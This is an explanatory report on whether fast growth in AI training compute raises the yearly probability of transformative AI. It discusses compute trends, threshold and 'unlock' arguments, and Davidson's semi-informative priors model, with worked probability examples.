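# Does rapid growth in AI compute raise the yearly chance of transformative AI?

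## The question and the terms it uses

Developers train modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems by having a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until the model does well on its training examples. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and that amount is called compute. The compute used to train the largest systems has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. This growth must eventually slow because money, chips and electricity are finite. This report supposes that AI able to transform the economy will arrive at some unknown date, and asks whether it is more likely to arrive in a year when compute is growing fast than in a year when compute is growing slowly.

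### The finding that started the debate

The dispute took its present shape with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post in which researchers at the AI company estimated how many operations had gone into training well-known systems since 2012. Their series runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Between the two, the compute of the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold in under six years, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the older pattern in which chips double in power about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. (OpenAI first published a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure that the forecasting group AI Impacts copied down at the time, and later changed it to 3.4. Both still circulate.)

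OpenAI's researchers estimated training compute mostly by counting operations. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images and showed it each one 90 times. Processing an image once took about 0.75 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition, or 1.5 billion single operations. Training took about three times as many, because it also runs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes more computation than processing the image. The total is about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The researchers thought their estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold difference between the two systems.

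AI compute has grown partly because chips improved, but mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once on one model and their employers kept paying for them.

People drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, cited them a few weeks later in his *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* to the US House of Representatives, in a section headed "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) He expected large yearly increases for at least five more years, but said that nobody yet knew whether they would be enough. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post of March 2019, describes the same first reaction, that powerful AI must be closer than people thought. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that the trend would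 become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years, but might first pass some interesting milestones, such as the compute needed to simulate a human brain through childhood. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the natural reading was pessimistic, because if the field had been using far more compute than anyone realised, then each unit of compute had been producing less progress than anyone realised.

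### Compute

Compute here means a number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). People also use the word loosely for the speed of a chip or for the chips themselves.

Training compute is the part of a developer's compute that goes into training one model. It includes pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. It also includes later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. It excludes earlier trial runs and the compute later used to serve users. The research group Epoch AI separates final training runs from experimental ones in its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the largest developers' compute between research, training and use.

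Confusing a company's total spending on compute with the compute used in a single training run leads to bad comparisons. Quartz (2026) reported testimony in which Brockman put OpenAI's computing bill at roughly $30 million in 2017 and a projected $50 billion in 2026. That is well over a thousandfold increase, but it is in dollars and covers all of the company's computing, so we can't infer the size of a single training run from it.

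OpenAI counted the compute used to train each model because that number seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models are. It is a somewhat worse proxy now than it was in 2018, because developers have since learned to get better answers by running a trained model for longer on each question, and the training total doesn't include that compute.

Growth this fast is easiest to express in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A 300,000-fold increase is about 5.5 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's trend ran at roughly one a year. Growth of 4.5 times a year, closer to the recent pace, is about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, while Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives 0.15. Orders of magnitude are also useful because each tenfold increase in training compute has historically brought a steady gain in performance, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by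 the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours last updated in October 2026. Going from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would then matter about as much as going from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, although it takes ten times as many operations.

### Algorithms, effective compute and brute force

Compute is only one source of improvement in AI. Another is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, which takes two easily confused forms. A new method may reach a known level of performance with less compute, or it may reach a level that no amount of compute could reach before.

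Savings in compute are the easier form of algorithmic progress to measure. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) fixed the level of performance at AlexNet's accuracy on a standard set of images and counted the operations later designs needed to reach it. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet had. They thought this figure missed most of the progress, because it counts only savings made after someone has first reached the chosen level. They gave the example of Go, where enlarging DQN, an earlier system that learned to play video games, until it matched the first AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute. No one ran that experiment, so the saving was never measured.

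Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. For 2012 to 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's estimate of growth in training compute, 300,000-fold, by a 25-fold efficiency gain and got 7.5 million. This estimates how many times more compute a developer would have needed to bring 2012 models up to the 2018 level by scaling alone. Their definition of scaling allows more compute, a bigger model, the extra data it needs and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

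In this debate, "brute force" roughly means getting better results by applying known methods with more compute and data, without finding new methods. Computer scientists use the term more narrowly, for programs that try every possibility in turn. Few people think today's AI works that way, and the argument about the limits of brute force does not depend on whether it does.

Effective compute is a convenient abstraction that multiplies two factors, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that it has grown about 22 billion-fold since 2014 for systems that process text, with slightly under two-thirds of that growth (counted in orders of magnitude) coming from physical compute. The algorithmic factor is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of its growth that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. An efficiency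 gain measured on one task may also fail to carry over to another, as Hernandez and Brown warned about their own result.

Brute force and new methods are also hard to separate. Part of the 300,000-fold increase in compute was possible only because researchers had invented ways to train on thousands of chips at once. More recently, according to 80,000 Hours, developers got reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, which had not seemed to work before 2023, and then devoted rapidly growing amounts of compute to it. People could classify this as either insight or scaling, and much of the disagreement depends on which they choose.

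### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or science on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term is defined by the AI's effects, whatever its abilities. Many forecasts are instead about AGI, which is defined by ability, though definitions vary. Brockman told Congress in 2018 that OpenAI used the term to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. 80,000 Hours uses it to mean a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only roughly median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a weakly defined term" in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) and gave an even looser description.

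A system at the level of the median person would presumably arrive before one that beats people at nearly everything, so two forecasters who agree about the technology could still give different dates for "AGI" if they define it differently. Either AGI or transformative AI could also arrive without the other. A system that excels at research but handles office politics badly might transform science without being AGI, and Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. The question here is about transformative AI, so forecasts of AGI are relevant but predict a different event.

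### Yearly chance and cumulative chance

The yearly chance, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In its explanation of a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, Epoch AI writes the equivalent for AGI as P(AGI next year | no AGI yet), where the upright bar means "given that". The cumulative chance is the probability that transformative AI arrives by a given date.

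If the yearly chance of transformative AI is a steady 5%, the probability of getting through one year without it is 95%, and the probability of getting through ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The cumulative chance over ten years is therefore about 40%. This is less than the 50% obtained by adding ten yearly chances of 5%, because each later year counts only if transformative AI has not already arrived. For the same reason, the probability today that it arrives in exactly the tenth year is only 3.2%, even though the yearly chance in that year is still 5%. In a forecast, the probability of arrival in each later calendar year can therefore fall while the yearly chance stays constant.

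Forecasts with the same ten-year total can also place it in quite different years. The yearly chances in this table are invented to make the point:

| Forecast | Yearly chance, years 1–5 | Yearly chance, years 6–10 | Arrival in years 1–5 | Arrival in years 6–10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Early | 8% | 1.9% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 40.1% |
| Late | 1.9% | 8% | 9.1% | 31.0% | 40.1% |

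Someone who hears only the total cannot tell these forecasts apart. But after five years without transformative AI, the chance for the following five years is 9% on the early forecast, 23% on the steady one and 34% on the late one. A yearly chance can rise or fall over time, while a cumulative chance can only rise or stay level as the date moves later. The dispute about compute is over whether the yearly chance rises and falls in step with compute growth.

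All these figures are degrees of belief. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report from Coefficient Giving, Davidson describes his own probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. The yearly chance a forecaster assigns can therefore change because the world changes, for example if chip production stalls, or because the forecaster learns something, such as that a very large training run gave disappointing results.

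### The two arguments

The argument that fast growth raises the yearly chance starts from a compute threshold, the unknown amount of training compute needed for transformative AI given the algorithms of the time. If compute grows several-fold in a year, it passes through more of the range where the threshold might lie than it would in a year of slow growth, so the chance of reaching the threshold that year is higher. The yearly chance falls once growth slows. 80,000 Hours expects a substantial fall if AI that can contribute to AI research has not appeared by 2028–2032.

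The counter-argument is that growth in compute has mostly supported brute-force methods, which are close to their limits. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued early on that compute would probably soon stop growing at the same rate, and that progress would then depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware. If later gains have to come from algorithmic insight, the speed at which companies add chips is a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

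## Why faster compute growth would raise the chance per year

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Davidson on one of his models, argued in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if nobody knows how much compute AI needs, a period that runs through the possible amounts four times as fast has "a very elevated chance of AI per year". He cited Epoch AI's data, in which the compute used for machine learning systems has risen by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since the early 1950s. A little more than half of that rise came between 1952 and 2010, and the rest since, so growth went from roughly 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to 0.9.

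The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some amount of training compute would be enough for transformative AI, given the algorithms of the time.
2. Nobody knows what that amount is, and sensible guesses span many orders of magnitude.
3. Developers have not reached it yet.
4. So the chance of reaching it this year depends on how much of the remaining range compute passes through this year.

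Shulman used biology to set rough bounds on the range. For the lower bound, he thought the compute in one minute of a fruit fly's life would probably not be enough. The upper bound was the compute needed to rerun evolution by brute force, minus some easy savings, such as not trying the same fatal mutation a billion times or not discarding everything a network had learned at the end of each generation. In the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly between those bounds, then lowered it for the next five or ten years because nothing at the time looked close to AGI. By 2023 he expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining range in about ten years, so he put about half of his probability there, assuming people ever build AGI. If that probability is spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of AGI is 5% in the first year and, if it has not arrived by then,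 9% in the tenth.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same view. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that he used to think it unreasonable to single out this decade for AGI. Because we don't know what AGI requires, he thought a forecast should be spread over many decades. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. Spreading it evenly over years in effect assumes that every year brings the same amount of progress. He expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and more than ten this decade, far faster than Moore's law ever delivered.

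### From the premises to a number

The premises give a simple formula:

> yearly chance ≈ (orders of magnitude covered in the year × probability density at the present level) ÷ probability that the threshold still lies ahead

The probability density is the probability a forecaster gives to each order of magnitude near the present level of compute. The division accounts for the levels that compute has already reached without producing transformative AI.

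Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten orders of magnitude of compute. This and the other worked numbers below are illustrations. The probability density is then 10% per order of magnitude. If compute is multiplied by 4.5 each year, it covers 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, so the yearly chance is 6.5%. If it is multiplied by 1.5, it covers 0.18, and the yearly chance is 1.8%.

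The slow rate is plausible. 80,000 Hours estimates growth of about 50% a year if the supply of chip-making machines limits production. In the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, growth drops from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year once funding stops rising, which is almost the same proportional slowdown.

Now suppose five years of fast growth pass without transformative AI. Compute has covered 3.3 of the ten orders of magnitude, so the threshold must be in the other 6.7. The chance for the sixth year is 9.7% if growth stays fast and 2.6% if it slows. Five years of failure raise the chance for the sixth because the example assumes that the threshold is definitely in the range, so ruling out some orders of magnitude makes the others more likely.

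That assumption is much too strong, since transformative AI may need something that no amount of compute provides. The second row of the table gives this possibility a 50% probability and halves the other probabilities. The third row is again based on the assumption that some amount of compute suffices, but it replaces the even spread with a bell curve centred five orders of magnitude ahead, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

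| Belief about the threshold | First year, fast growth | First year, slow growth | After five fast years, fast growth | After five fast years, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over ten orders of magnitude | 6.5% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| The same, with 50% on "no amount suffices" | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Bell curve centred five orders of magnitude ahead | 0.9% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 3.1% |

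If there is initially a 50% chance that no amount of compute is enough for transformative AI, each year without it has two opposing effects. It narrows the range of compute that might still be enough, which raises the yearly chance. It also makes it more likely that no amount is enough, which lowers the yearly chance. That probability rises from 50% to 60% after five years of fast compute growth. The yearly chance barely rises because the two effects nearly cancel.

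In the first two rows, a fast year has 3.7 times the chance of a slow year that starts from the same level. That ratio doesn't depend on the width of the range or on the weight given to "no amount suffices". For example, doubling the range to twenty orders of magnitude would halve both first-year figures, so their ratio would stay the same. The argument is therefore better for comparing years than for estimating the chance in any one of them.

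Even the ratio is probably too high, because the example leaves out algorithmic progress. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the threshold, which has the same effect as adding compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that they make each unit of training compute about three times as effective every year. If that continued regardless of compute growth, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold in a slow year (1.5 × 3) and 13.5-fold in a fast one (4.5 × 3). If the threshold were equally likely to fall in any of ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, the chance would be 6.5% in the slow year and 11.3% in the fast year, reducing the ratio from 3.7 to 1.7. The actual reduction depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute growth slowed.

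### Is there a single threshold?

AI systems have gained abilities gradually, and it might seem artificial to talk about one amount of compute at which everything changes.

There is decent evidence that AI capability rises gradually with compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied how time horizon varies with training compute in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Within each family, the algorithms stay much the same while training compute varies. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. One shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families,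 and 95% after correcting for some models having an inefficient balance of size and data. The line flattened a little at the top, and for most of the models they inferred the time horizon from scores on other tests. They don't regard the result as decisive, but it shows no sign of a jump.

Even if AI capabilities rise smoothly with training compute, there can still be a threshold for transformative AI, because nobody knows how capable a model must be to reach it. One estimate is that with ten times more training compute, a model can do tasks about 2.8 times as long. Suppose a forecaster can't say whether transformative AI must handle projects that take a week or a year, which is about fifty times longer. At that rate, the forecaster's uncertainty about the training compute needed spans nearly four orders of magnitude.

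Gradual improvement can also have sudden effects. Shulman gave the example of a self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate, which is close to useless because insuring it would cost far more than the driver's wages it saves. Most of the economic value arrives only when the car is about as safe as a human driver. He expected AI research to be similar, with stronger bottlenecks leaving more of the benefit until the end.

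Uneven abilities are a bigger problem for the argument. According to 80,000 Hours, AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems by October 2026 but still couldn't do most jobs. The best models could complete tasks of over 16 hours half the time, but only tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. If coding is half of a software engineer's work, making it ten times faster only about doubles what the engineer gets done. When a transformation needs several abilities together, the threshold depends on the last one to arrive. This pushes the threshold further away and changes the shape of the distribution.

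Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, both formerly of Epoch AI, hold a similar view. In a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu described progress as a series of "unlocks", first complex games, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. He counted roughly one unlock for every three orders of magnitude of compute. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and he thought there might be three or four left before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. He suggested that the abilities still missing might include coherence over very long tasks, autonomy, and a full understanding of images and sound as well as text.

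The yearly chance depends heavily on how many unlocks are missing. Suppose they arrive at random, at an average of one per three orders of magnitude of compute growth. If transformative AI needs one more, a year of growth at 4.5 times has about a 20% chance of providing it, and 3.5 orders of magnitude of growth have a 69% chance. If it needs three more, those chances fall to about 0.15% and 11%. Fast growth helps in both cases, but someone who believes three unlocks are missing has little reason to think that next year will be dangerous or exciting.

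Counting unlocks is subjective because people can divide up abilities differently. AI has also made progress on some of the missing abilities since. In 2025 Erdil pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude could explain how to get through a cave in *Pokémon Red* but then got stuck there for 48 hours. By 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, Anthropic's Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours using only screen images. Besiroglu had asked for a model that could finish an arbitrary new game that nobody had written about, so this result doesn't meet his test, but it does suggest that the list of missing abilities was at least somewhat shorter than it looked.

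The absence of transformative AI doesn't establish the premise that developers are still below the compute threshold. They might already have enough compute while researchers are still learning how to use it. Something similar happened with reasoning. OpenAI made o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, a model it already had. If such delays are common, some of the chance added by a year of fast compute growth would fall in later years. The yearly chance would then lag behind compute growth and stay elevated for a while after growth slowed.

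### How to spread the uncertainty

Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude is more plausible than spreading it evenly over the raw number of operations, which would put most of it near the top of the range. If the threshold were equally likely to be any number between 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP, there would be a 90% chance that it was above 10<sup>36</sup>, which hardly anyone believes. Treating each tenfold increase alike also makes sense if each has brought a similar gain in performance.

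But an even spread is a substantive assumption too. Someone considering one route to AI, such as simulating evolution, would normally have a best guess at how much compute it needs and give less probability to amounts far from that guess. An even spread is reasonable only if many routes might work and the best guesses for them are spread across the whole range. The forecaster also has to choose where the range ends, and a sharp cut-off at either end is hard to defend.

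If two years begin at the same level of compute, the one with faster growth has the higher chance. But the years of fastest growth aren't necessarily the years with the highest chance, because slow growth through a likely part of the range can add more than fast growth through an unlikely part. In the bell-curve row of the table, the first fast year has a chance of 0.9%, while a slow year that starts after five fast ones has 3.1%. To expect the highest chance in the years of fastest growth, a forecaster also has to think that the density is reasonably high at the levels compute is passing through now.

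Forecasters disagree a lot about how likely a large increase in compute would be to produce transformative AI. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs). Developers whose largest training runs actually used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could then have used 10<sup>35</sup>. He gave a 90% chance that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose model he was discussing, had put the chance at about 50%. If each had spread that probability evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude, which neither did, Kokotajlo's density would be 7.5% per order of magnitude and Cotra's 4.2%. His first-year chance would then be almost twice hers at any rate of compute growth. He calculated that even raising Cotra's 50% to 80% would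 move the median date in her model from around 2050 to around 2040.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, draws on Cotra's work to set the training requirement for AGI at 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP, with a range from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>. Aschenbrenner cites estimates that GPT-4's training took between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the bottom of *GATE*'s range is seven or eight orders of magnitude higher. A forecaster who believed that range, and expected no help from better algorithms, would see almost no chance of AGI in the first decade after GPT-4, however quickly compute grew. Estimates based on the brain and on evolution vary too widely to settle how much compute AGI needs.

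### Whose compute counts?

OpenAI's 2018 figures, like most of the trends quoted since, describe the largest training runs. One version of Davidson's trial model, as Epoch AI describes it, also tracks the largest amount of compute used so far, and counts each 1% rise in it as another attempt at AGI. Garfinkel pointed out in a footnote that OpenAI's figures are clearly relevant if progress depends on what the single best-equipped team can do, but he thought they imply relatively little if it depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

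The threshold as defined here is an amount of compute for training one model, so someone eventually has to do a run that large, which is a reason to look at the largest runs. But researchers find new methods through experiments, most of which are much smaller. Whitfill and colleagues count both. In their model, training compute raises a system's time horizon directly, while the compute spent on experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. They used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's figures to estimate the company's total research compute from 2018 to 2025, and found that it grew at nearly the same exponential rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models. Given this, their model implies that halving the growth of research compute would halve the growth of time horizons. The similar growth rates alone can't establish this, since many other things grew over the same years. The causal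 claim depends on the model's assumptions, in particular that experiments are limited by compute and not by researchers.

Compute per researcher has grown more slowly than either total. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. If a company's staff grew at that rate and its research compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, compute per employee would grow by a factor of 2.8, or 0.45 orders of magnitude. Using this in the even-spread example would lower the first-year chance from 6.5% to 4.5%. I doubt anyone should use this measure alone, because hiring another good researcher counts as a step backwards under it.

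The history of reasoning models offers some support to each side. According to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million worth of compute on the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, an amount many groups could afford. Besiroglu replies to this kind of example that the method looks cheap only today. The reinforcement learning worked because it started from a base model that a large training run had already produced. In 2015, a team that wanted to build a reasoning model would first have had to train a base model on tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words.

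The choice of compute measure affects the yearly chance mainly when the measures grow at different speeds, as they have lately. 80,000 Hours says that growth in pretraining compute has slowed somewhat as developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, while the total compute for training and running AI still triples each year. Tripling is an increase of 0.48 orders of magnitude, which would make the first-year chance in the even-spread example 4.8%, lower than 6.5% but still well above the 1.8% of a slow year.

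### "Sooner" and "more likely ever"

Garfinkel also objected that faster growth mostly moves the expected date forward for people who already believed a threshold was near, and gives others little reason to start believing it. If there is a threshold and compute is growing faster than people had thought, developers might reach it in five years instead of ten. *Retrospective Book Review*, an AGI Friday newsletter post about Aschenbrenner's essays, makes the same point, suggesting that AGI may have been decades away and that huge spending on compute may be compressing those decades into years.

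Faster growth does not raise the chance that transformative AI ever arrives if compute would eventually cover the same range at either speed. In the even-spread example, compute covers all ten orders of magnitude in about 15 years if it grows 4.5 times a year, and in about 57 years if it grows 1.5 times a year. Transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually at either rate, or has a 50% chance if half the probability is on "no amount suffices".

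The yearly chance is still higher on the fast path, because that path covers the same total in about a quarter of the time. Without the "no amount suffices" option, the chance of arrival within ten years is 65% on the fast path and 18% on the slow one. Saying that transformative AI "only comes sooner" therefore means the same as saying that its yearly chance is higher. Garfinkel's point is a good objection to treating fast growth as evidence that a threshold exists, but not to the argument about yearly chances.

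Garfinkel also said that, to make a convincing threshold argument, proponents would have to estimate the required compute from evidence unrelated to current returns, predict that developers will reach that amount before growth hits a wall, and show that having it would be nearly enough to build capable systems quickly. He thought it very difficult to do all three well. The argument from a spread of possible thresholds doesn't need a single estimate, only some probability that the threshold lies below the wall. But it still has to meet his last condition. A forecaster who is 95% sure that extra compute won't be enough should reduce the first-year chance from 6.5% to about 0.3%.

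Faster growth raises the chance that transformative AI ever arrives if slow growth would end at a lower level of compute. For example, an investment boom might pay for training runs that a cautious industry would never fund. Slow growth also leaves more time in which a war or a lasting ban could stop it before compute reaches the threshold. If the chance of a permanent stop is 2% each year, the chance of ever reaching the threshold in the even-spread example is about 86% with fast growth and 59% with slow growth.

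## A model that counts each increase in compute as another attempt

The threshold argument depends on a view of how much compute transformative AI might take. In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson tried to forecast AGI without one. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much compute they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

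His method treats AI research as a long series of attempts that have all failed so far. An attempt can mean a year of work or a small increase in compute. If it means an increase in compute, faster compute growth produces more attempts per year and so a higher yearly chance of transformative AI.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown probability of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

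Every attempt to build AGI has failed so far, so the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds after n failures. With one trial a year from 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI was then 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high. With no failures yet to count, the rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. Only failures lower the estimate, so one that starts too high is still too high after 64 years.

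The chance of AGI in the early years also depends on how long each trial is. Over the first ten years, it is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials. Nothing about AI research makes one trial length more natural than another.

### The four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's structure but let the forecaster choose four inputs.

The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how far each failure lowers the estimate, and Laplace's rule sets it at 1. The start date determines which failures count, and the definition of a trial determines how many there have been. The chance on the next trial after n failures is

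> 1 ÷ (1/p + n/v)

With one virtual success this becomes 1/(1/p + n).

Davidson chose p by comparing AGI with other hard projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes is biased towards optimism, so he took from it a cautious estimate of 1/300 a year and an optimistic one of 1/50. He also applied the same reasoning to other inventions. If scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, and the expected number to arrive within a decade is less than 0.5, p has to be below about 1/100. He estimated 1/170 from data on mathematical conjectures, though he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. That figure gives a 25% chance of success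 in the first 100 years of trying and 50% in the first 299.

He chose v, the number of virtual successes, by considering how much a forecaster's estimate should change after repeated failure. Suppose the yearly chance, p, starts at 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. If v is 1, the chance falls to 1/150, which seemed reasonable to him. If v is 10, it falls only to 1/105, and if v is 0.1, it falls to 1/600. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

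Starting the count in 5000 BC instead of 1956 lowers Davidson's central estimate by only one or two percentage points. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since then, but technology changed very slowly for most of that time, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. After adjusting for this, Davidson found a few hundred failed trials before 1956, rather than thousands.

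That estimate is easy to reproduce. With p = 1/300 and 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364. For the year after that it is 364/365, and so on. When the sixteen fractions up to 2036 are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels and leaves 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 4.2%. With p at 1/1,000 it would be 1.5%, and with p at 1/100 it would be 8.9%. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model, gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability, but 4% is the result for 2036.)

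Sixty-four years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Anyone who started out thinking that AGI would probably take centuries should hardly be surprised that it has taken more than 64 years. In this model, a very low forecast therefore has to come from a low p, and the long record of failure is a poor reason to think that AGI must be far off, though people often cite it.

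### Counting researchers and compute

Calendar years leave out how much work researchers do in them. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years that have gone into AI. He used percentages because he was unsure by several orders of magnitude how much research AGI needs, and because they fit a standard economic model of research:

> growth in A = δ × L × A<sup>φ</sup>

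A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. If φ is below 1, as evidence from other fields suggests, each 1% increase in total researcher-years raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson also assumed that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

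The effective number of researchers across all American research grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson treated this as the normal growth rate when he set p at 1/300. The number of AI researchers seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half normal years. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

His third definition uses compute instead of research. Each 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system counts as one trial, so a tenfold rise counts as about 231. He would have preferred to use the total compute spent on AI research, but that is harder to measure. Under his definition, there are no trials in a year without a new record, however many smaller models developers train.

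Davidson needed an exchange rate between compute and research to find p for these much smaller trials. He defined X as the number of doublings of the largest training run that are worth one doubling of total researcher-years, so a high X gives compute little weight. He estimated X from Hernandez and Brown's measurement of a 44-fold reduction, or about 5.5 halvings, in the compute needed over seven years. Total researcher-years probably doubled about once in that period. He used 5 as his central value, but noted that the true figure could be higher because research also contributes in ways other than reducing the compute needed.

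Ordinary growth of 4.3% a year counts as 4.2 research trials, so each trial has a first-trial probability of about 1/1,270. If five compute trials are equivalent to one research trial, that probability is about 1/6,300 for each compute trial. The calculations below use 1/6,200, a nearly identical figure obtained by working back from Davidson's published results.

To count the failures, he started from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought eleven orders of magnitude more compute, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3, the largest model of the time, with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The lower price of compute and the higher spending together make an increase of 17.7 orders of magnitude, or about 4,090 failed trials.

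For the years to 2036 he expected compute to become another 100 times cheaper, and tried two guesses about how much developers would spend on the largest training run. These are his results for AGI by 2036 when the calendar-year p is 1/300:

| Largest training run by 2036 | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| $100 billion | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |

The heading of his second spending table also reads "$100 million", but he writes $100 billion in the text, and only the larger sum produces the numbers in the table.

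Davidson averaged these results with those of three other methods, which use estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution. This raised his central figure for compute trials to 15%. His results for AGI by 2036 under each definition were:

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
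| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

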